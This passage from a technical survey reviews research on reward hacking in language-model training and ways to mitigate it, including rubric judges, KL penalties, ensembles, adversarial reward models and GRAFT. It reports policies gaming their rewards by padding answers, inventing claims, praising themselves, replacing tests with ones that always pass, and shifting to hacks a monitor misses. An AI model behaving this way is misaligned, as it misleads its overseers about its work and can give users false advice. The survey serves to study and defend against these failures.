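The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. Language models sorted the errors, so the rough balance between types is more reliable than the exact proportions.

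Having three leading models grade every criterion is expensive. The researchers therefore proposed a warning signal that needs only the policy, the self-internalization gap. The policy first answers each question with the rubric $C$ in its prompt. The researchers then compare how probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

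where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, its gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

Such answers set a high standard. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without them. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward rose almost to the end and so gave no reason to stop. But the gap is measured against the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric itself.

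### When the rubric is at fault

The medical run with the strong judge looked successful by every measure so far. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once using the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

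| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as facts, disclaimers or types of formatting. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, these rewards made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while checks for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones.

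A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not everything false or irrelevant that it might add. The theorems on omitted qualities describe this incompleteness. If the Mill Bridge rubric lacked its last criterion, summary A would score 0.75, while a summary that added the bus detour and an invented toll to A would score 1.0.

No people took part in this comparison, and the graders without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and placed special emphasis on false claims. The disagreement is therefore partly between two lists of criteria, which makes the figure of 78.4 percent a less neutral measure. It still counts against the rubrics, since patients presumably want correct answers. The decline was also smaller in other settings, such as the science run with the strong judge, where the overall rating fell by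 only 0.31.

A rubric may fail to protect a quality even when it includes a criterion for it, because a response can make up the lost points on easier criteria. With all four Mill Bridge criteria, the summary with the invented toll scores 0.8, the same as A, because the points it earns for the detour cancel out the penalty for the false claim.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a severe case of reward hacking in medical advice. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

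The researchers detected the incentive without training a model, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the Mill Bridge criteria on the closure, its reason and unsupported claims form one group, summary A still scores 0.8, but the summary with the toll drops to 0.2.

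ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and the HealthBench score also rose, to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42 percent recovered almost nothing. The method of adding up points was therefore a large part of the problem. Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria, though the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the other requirements.

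In the same study, two judges compared answers from before and after ordinary rubric training without seeing a rubric, and their preferences varied greatly with the subject and the judge. In medicine, they preferred the original model in 66 and 94 percent of cases. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained one. In science, one judge chose the original in 1 percent of cases and the other in 90 percent. A comparison without a rubric is a useful additional check, but on this evidence it can't replace the true reward.

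### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's preferences the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one. Their reward was

$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct.

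Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The reward with the bonus kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The starting point varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
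| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, perhaps because training for quality also made the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule. Once hacking had begun, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format, which the model produced only 66 percent of the time even when asked for it directly.

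The damage also varied by bonus. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, while training with the bonus for blessings raised it only slightly, to 43.2. A real judge's biases may be weaker than a fixed bonus of 0.5, or several may act together, so we can't infer from these figures how much damage ordinary training does.

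Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs, without seeing the bonus, for the point where hacking starts. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases, probably because a stylistic habit is hard to notice without comparing early and late answers.

A judge can also have a flaw that no policy finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare mathematical answers with known solutions and sometimes accept worthless text. They multiplied how often the starting policy writes each kind of worthless text by how often the judge accepts it. Text that is accepted 90 percent of the time but appears once in 10,000 answers yields far less reward than text that is accepted half the time and appears once in 100. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation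 occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only 6. The researchers had to add examples of the worthless text to the policy's earlier training because no exploitation appeared in 300 steps without them.

### Rubrics that ask for an unsupported answer

Experts' time is expensive, so language models now write many rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks that have no supported answer. Each task supplies a few documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't justify. A good rubric should reward admitting that the documents don't justify it.

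One task asks for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A language model nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%" because there were no trials, though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect. An answer that confidently gave 0.0 percent scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

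In the main test, eleven models wrote rubrics. Claude Opus 5, one of the eleven, then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A judge graded that answer and an honest one, and Claude Opus 5 also checked the designed answer against a certificate, a prepared statement of what the documents did and didn't support. A rubric counted as exploited if the designed answer violated the certificate but scored at least as well as the honest one. This happened on 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, and on 36 to 98 percent of 45 especially difficult tasks. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the difficult tasks, so better rubrics were possible, at least for an author who already knew what the documents did and didn't support.

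A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the difficult tasks, it lowered the rates for three of the models from 36 to 22 percent, from 42 to 36 percent, and from 67 to 49 percent. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker, the rate was 33, 67 or 76 percent. The test is harsher than training in one respect, because the attacking model could read the rubric. A policy normally sees only the question and has to discover what the rubric rewards by trial and error.

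### Attempts to write better rubrics

A poor rubric can make a language model a less accurate judge than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone.

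Recursive decomposition starts from eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the criterion is too broad to separate good answers from mediocre ones, and a language model splits it into narrower ones. The method also discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's and removes duplicates. Rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3 percent.

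More criteria help only if they add information. Shen and colleagues bound the judge's error rate with an expression that falls as

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

rises, where $\mu$ measures how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and correlations of the criteria's errors. For $m$ equally good criteria with equal weights and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, this is proportional to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, 20 criteria are worth only about 1.9 independent ones. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that overlap.

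Training on these rubrics raised one model's reward by up to 160 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other rubrics. A higher reward alone is weak evidence of quality. The trained models also did better on HealthBench's hardest questions, which is more convincing, although those answers are also graded with rubrics.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. In one case, the answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and the original rubric checked only the name. The same model, with separate instructions for each role, then confirms the fault and revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer loses marks and a review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats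 for up to seven rounds.

With the repaired rubrics, the grader picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, averaged over nine tests, compared with 70.1 percent with unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent with the best rival method. On one benchmark the number of criteria grew only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria. When a model described possible faults without writing a faulty answer, accuracy was only 71.7 percent.

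Yang and colleagues then trained three models on the rubrics, and their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some of the gains were small. The strongest model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.0 to 42.4 percent with the repaired rubrics, and to 41.7 percent with the unrepaired ones. The comparisons cover finished models, so they don't show whether quality would have peaked and fallen in a longer run.

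Rubric dropout leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random subset of them at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one answer beats another by 6 points, and training drops each criterion with probability one half. The average lead becomes 3 points. If the whole lead came from one criterion, it is either 0 or 6 points at each step, with a standard deviation of 3. If it came from six criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is about 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a much noisier signal than a broad improvement, which may slow the policy in learning the trick.

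*Rubric Dropout* reports that dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, raising a stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, since a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. The method slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

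Developers can also add criteria against exploits they have seen. Mahmoud and colleagues describe an earlier group that noticed models adding long evaluations of their own work, which misled the judge, and wrote criteria to penalise this. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an average score of 0.83 for responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The average fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone, though some of the drop may reflect stricter grading. Like the guard rules for the news summariser, these criteria work only against faults that somebody has already noticed.

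### How far rubrics help

A rubric's main advantage over a single score is that people can read it. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace each wrong credit to a particular criterion and compare the judge's explanation with the panel's. An ordinary reward model's output doesn't allow either check. A developer who finds a bad criterion can also rewrite it without collecting new preferences or training a new scorer.

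Rubrics also work much better with a strong judge, as the lower exploitation rates show. But a strong judge is expensive to use in training, where it has to grade every answer. In the dropout experiments, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. Falling prices should make strong judges easier to use in training, and the large difference in exploitation rates suggests that a better judge is among the most useful things a team can pay for.

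A better judge, though, won't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. In the medical run with the strong judge, the training score, the panel's rubric score, the self-internalization gap and the HealthBench score all improved together. The loss of accuracy and concision became visible only when the graders stopped using the rubric.

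## Limiting the optimiser and repairing the reward

Rubric repairs, like the checks Liu's group added to MetricX, correct particular faults in one reward. Developers also use more general remedies that limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, keep renewing the reward, or control which parts of the model learn from a suspicious output. All of these still depend on someone detecting a problem, such as a drop in quality or one typical exploit.

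### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in Gao's formulas.) The penalty has much the same purpose as the likelihood term that kept the ROUGE-trained summariser readable, but it needs no human-written texts.

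The best policy under this objective has an exact formula,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute this into the objective. The result is

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

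The policy has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

The optimal model under the penalty therefore multiplies each text's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. Suppose the starting model writes an exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit earns 1 point more than ordinary text.

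| Penalty strength β | Odds of the exploit against ordinary text | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a rare fault appear in nearly every output. Developers don't know an exploit's starting probability or its reward in advance, so they have to find a safe β by trial and error, judging the results with a measure other than the proxy reward.

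The same formula explains why the penalty keeps text fluent. A string of 50 random tokens, each with a starting probability of one in 100,000, has a total probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. At a β of 0.05, its reward would have to be about 29 points higher than that of ordinary text for it to become equally common, whereas the one-in-a-million exploit requires only 0.7 points more.

But the formula contains only the starting probability and the proxy reward. An unusually good summary with the same two values as the exploit becomes more common by the same amount, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses the good summary. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out that an error of $e$ points in the reward multiplies a text's weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$, relative to its weight under the best policy for the true reward.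 Overrating a text by half a point multiplies its weight by about 150 when β is 0.1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.05.

They also show that a developer can predict the result before training by sampling texts from the starting model, scoring them with both the proxy and a trusted measure, and averaging the trusted scores with weights proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt. But a sample of that size has only a 0.1 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit, so the prediction is least reliable for rare exploits.

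The penalty gives little protection when the starting model already produces the exploit fairly often, as with longer answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that it also gives little protection when the reward's errors have heavy tails. The penalty also pulls the policy back towards the starting model's own faults, because it measures distance from that model rather than from human-written text.

### What the penalty costs

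*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the penalty on school mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. In some runs, the reward came from an exact check of the answer, plus a little credit for format. In others, it came from a small language model acting as judge, which policies learned to fool with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

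| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty saved the larger model from collapse when the reward came from the judge, but it only held the smaller model back when the reward came from the exact check, which was hard to exploit. This helps to explain why the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty when training with rewards based on fixed rules. The case for keeping some restraint is much stronger for writing, where the reward usually comes from a judge or a reward model.

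The last column shows an alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the policy loses most of the gain. Their method subtracts a multiple of $\|\nabla J\|^2$, the squared length of the policy gradient, from the expected reward. This steers training towards broad regions where small changes to the policy affect the reward less, while letting the policy move far from the starting model. The method relies on the assumptions that the true reward changes smoothly between similar texts and that false peaks are narrow. The researchers acknowledge that it could favour a broad region of wrongly high rewards. A reward model's general preference for longer text might well create such a region.

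They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace $\pi_0$ in the penalty with the current policy. Resets are risky in theory, since two rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same optimum as one at 0.05, where the exploit takes over. But they raised a 1-billion-parameter summariser's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed β did as well. On another model, with 1.5 billion parameters, resets made no real difference. The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training falls well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common training methods gained much less proxy reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n selection came close.

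### Stopping early

A simpler limit is to stop training before quality falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the true reward often improves only for an initial period. The turning point is hard to find from the proxy reward, which can keep rising after quality falls. The translation model, for example, got its best BLEURT score when its output was already useless.

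A KL penalty may do little more than delay the turning point. According to Pang and colleagues, Gao's experiments showed that a stronger penalty changed how quickly the policy reached a given distance from the starting model but didn't improve the true reward at that distance.

Studies comparing early stopping with penalties disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With GPT-4 as the grader, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat one trained with a KL penalty. In Ackermann's chatbot experiments, every run was stopped early based on its win rate during training, and penalties still helped. A 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 26.3 percent to 44.2 percent with early stopping alone, to 52.8 percent with early stopping and a KL penalty, and to 59.2 percent with early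 stopping and the gradient penalty. The language model GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences behind the reward and the final verdicts, so these figures don't show what people would have preferred.

A single stopping point can't suit every prompt. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a mathematics model without any penalty, its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the second-hardest group fell from 39.0 to 37.6 percent.

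Early stopping requires a way to detect a fall in quality independently of the reward. None of the four measures in the medical rubric run provided this, because all of them relied on rubrics or similar criteria.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

Developers can keep retraining the reward model on preferences about the policy's latest outputs, instead of holding the policy near the texts that the reward model was trained on. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, raters see the padded answers and can rate them lower.

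*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulates this process, with the gold model labelling pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences, though some over-optimisation remained.

Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

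Cost is the main obstacle. Pang and colleagues note that translation requires bilingual speakers or professional translators, which limits how many rounds a project can afford. The method also depends on raters recognising each new fault, but raters would probably have approved the persuasive wrong answers from Wen's experiments in every round.

### Several scorers

Another way to improve a reward is to average the scores of several reward models, or use the lowest, in the hope that an exploit that raises one model's score won't raise the others. This works for errors that the models don't share. Suppose five reward models each have an individual error with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them overrate a false summary by half a point because the raters never checked causes. Averaging reduces the individual error to about 0.45, but the half point remains. At a β of 0.1, that half point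 still multiplies the odds of the false summary relative to accurate ones by about 150.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general version, in which the true reward of the best policy for the scorers' average approaches that of the best policy for their shared view as the number of scorers $n$ grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the shared view is wrong, adding scorers only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

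Experiments show that combining reward models can help but does not always prevent reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences to compare groups of reward models that shared a pretrained model with groups whose members were pretrained separately, and found several exploits that neither kind of group prevented. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged answers to mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while true accuracy fell. In the simulated rounds of labelling, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models gained more from being combined.

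In the translation experiments, combining different kinds of metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, gave better results. Choosing scorers with different weaknesses seems more useful than adding copies of the same design, but someone has to know how those weaknesses differ.

### A cap on the reward

A cap limits the reward any text can receive. In the KL example, if a cap reduces the exploit's lead from 1 point to 0.5 at a β of 0.05, the exploit's odds drop from 485 to 0.02, the same effect as doubling β. The cap doesn't change the rewards of texts that score below it, so it can be less restrictive than a stronger penalty.

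The theoretical support is limited. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the loss of true reward by the average size of the proxy's error times a constant, which in the worst case is

$$\frac{e^{2M/\beta}}{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute reward. A lower cap makes this constant smaller, but with $M = 1$ and a β of 0.1 it can still be nearly 5 billion, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

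Like the thresholds in hand-written rewards, a cap removes any reward for real improvement above it, and an exploit that reaches the cap still ties with the best honest text. A cap wouldn't have helped against the key-word summary, whose score was already capped at 1.

### Training the scorer against the policy

*RIVAL* replaces new human labels with a contest between two models. Researchers at the video company Bilibili wanted to translate informal Chinese subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's strong translations from a 7-billion-parameter model's weak ones, which it did with 99.5 percent accuracy, and then used it to train the weaker model. The reward rose steadily, but the weaker model learned to add content that wasn't in the subtitles. In GPT-4o's ratings, the gap in quality narrowed at first and then widened again.

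The weak translations used to train the reward model all came from before the policy's training. RIVAL therefore alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of policy training, the reward model learns to distinguish the strong translations from the policy's new translations and some from earlier rounds. The policy then trains on the updated reward.

| Subtitle translator | GPT-4o's average rating | COMETKiwi |
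|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| After one update | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| After two updates | 3.53 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o itself | 4.00 | 66.8 |

The first update took the result from worse than imitation to better, but the second lowered the rating. The researchers suspect that distinguishing strong from weak translations constrains the policy too little, so it can change in ways that don't improve quality.

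For news translation, they had the reward model predict BLEU as well. In English-to-Chinese translation, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over the updates without this addition, but rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it. The final COMETKiwi score was also slightly higher with the addition. A crude overlap metric helped to stabilise a learned one, as it had in the experiments with MetricX.

GPT-4o wrote the strong translations and also graded the subtitles, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's own style. The method also requires texts better than the policy's. Once the policy writes equally well, any difference the reward model still detects may be unrelated to quality.

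### Penalising the exploits that a monitor catches

If a program can recognise an exploit, training can subtract reward for it. *Countdown-Code* tested this penalty on a task where a computer can check every answer, and compared it with inoculation prompting, which asks for or permits the exploit during training and removes that instruction afterwards. Both methods reduced hacking below 20 percent, but the penalty kept more of the gain in correct answers. Removing hacked examples from the policy's earlier training data kept hacking near zero while correct answers rose to about 78 percent.

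The result changes if the monitor detects only some exploits. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles with a monitor that detected only one trick, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. Subtracting reward for that trick eliminated it, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. But the model had instead learned to delete the rule that each number may be used only once, and did so in about 26 percent of its answers.

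Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two small sets of new parameters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. Training then works as follows:

1. The model writes answers with both sets active, and the reward scores them as usual.
2. If the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the discardable set, at double strength.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the update changes both sets.
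4. A small share of training uses only the set to be kept, normally on a separate task that the model can't hack.
5. After training, the developers delete the discardable set.

Because flagged exploits keep their full reward, the policy gains nothing by switching to a kind that the monitor misses. With both sets active, the model used the known trick in up to 38 percent of answers. After the researchers deleted the discardable set, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6 percent, below the 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning, and the model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before. When they updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the hacking rate was still about 22 percent, so most of the benefit came from separating the updates.

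Six smaller experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, and in some of them the exploit was using ordinary words. In one, answers to simple questions about colour earned an extra 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor flagged every one except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to write sentences like "A banana is indeed yellow." GRAFT, here combined with a small amount of penalty training, largely removed both the flagged words and "indeed".

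Ward and colleagues suggest that the discardable set may absorb undetected hacks because it has already learned related behaviour, but they call their evidence for this weak. The set doesn't always absorb them. In an addition task, swapping the words the monitor caught with the words it missed left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. In a sorting task, the policy hacked so consistently that it never produced correct answers to learn from. GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

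The researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, so the 26 percent doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, not language models, and none of the tasks involved judging long pieces of writing. GRAFT needs a monitor that detects some exploits, and the exploits it misses must be similar enough to those it detects. It would do little about a fault such as an invented toll in a summary if no monitor had ever flagged an invented claim.

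### Learning from fixed examples

A policy can exploit a scorer's errors only if training searches for high-scoring outputs. Maximum-likelihood training on human examples avoids this search, and in the subtitle experiment imitation beat reinforcement learning with the first reward model. But the policy can't learn to write better than its examples except by chance, and it copies their faults. Imitation can also damage other abilities. In the *RIVAL* experiments, a model that imitated translations between Chinese and English dropped from 27.2 to 22.2 BLEU on English–German, compared with 25.3 after two RIVAL updates.

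Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of human choices without training a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the KL optimum in reverse. Since $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$, the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. The $Z$ terms cancel when the method compares two answers to the same prompt, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

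where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen summary changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training makes the chosen summary 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. At a β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the policy writes the chosen summary less often. The lost probability goes to other texts, possibly including some that no rater has seen.

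Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model, and the study of direct methods described earlier found the same rise and fall in quality. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also treats reward hacking as a problem for training on fixed preference data. Direct methods don't clearly give better results either. In Ackermann's summarisation tests, which used a large reward model as the grader, all four models beat the reference summaries less often with DPO than with KL-penalised reinforcement learning, by 0.5 to 16.3 percentage points.

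DPO relies on the recorded comparisons already containing the faults that matter. If training makes a new fault common, the data contains no rejected examples of it, so the fault does not show up in the loss.
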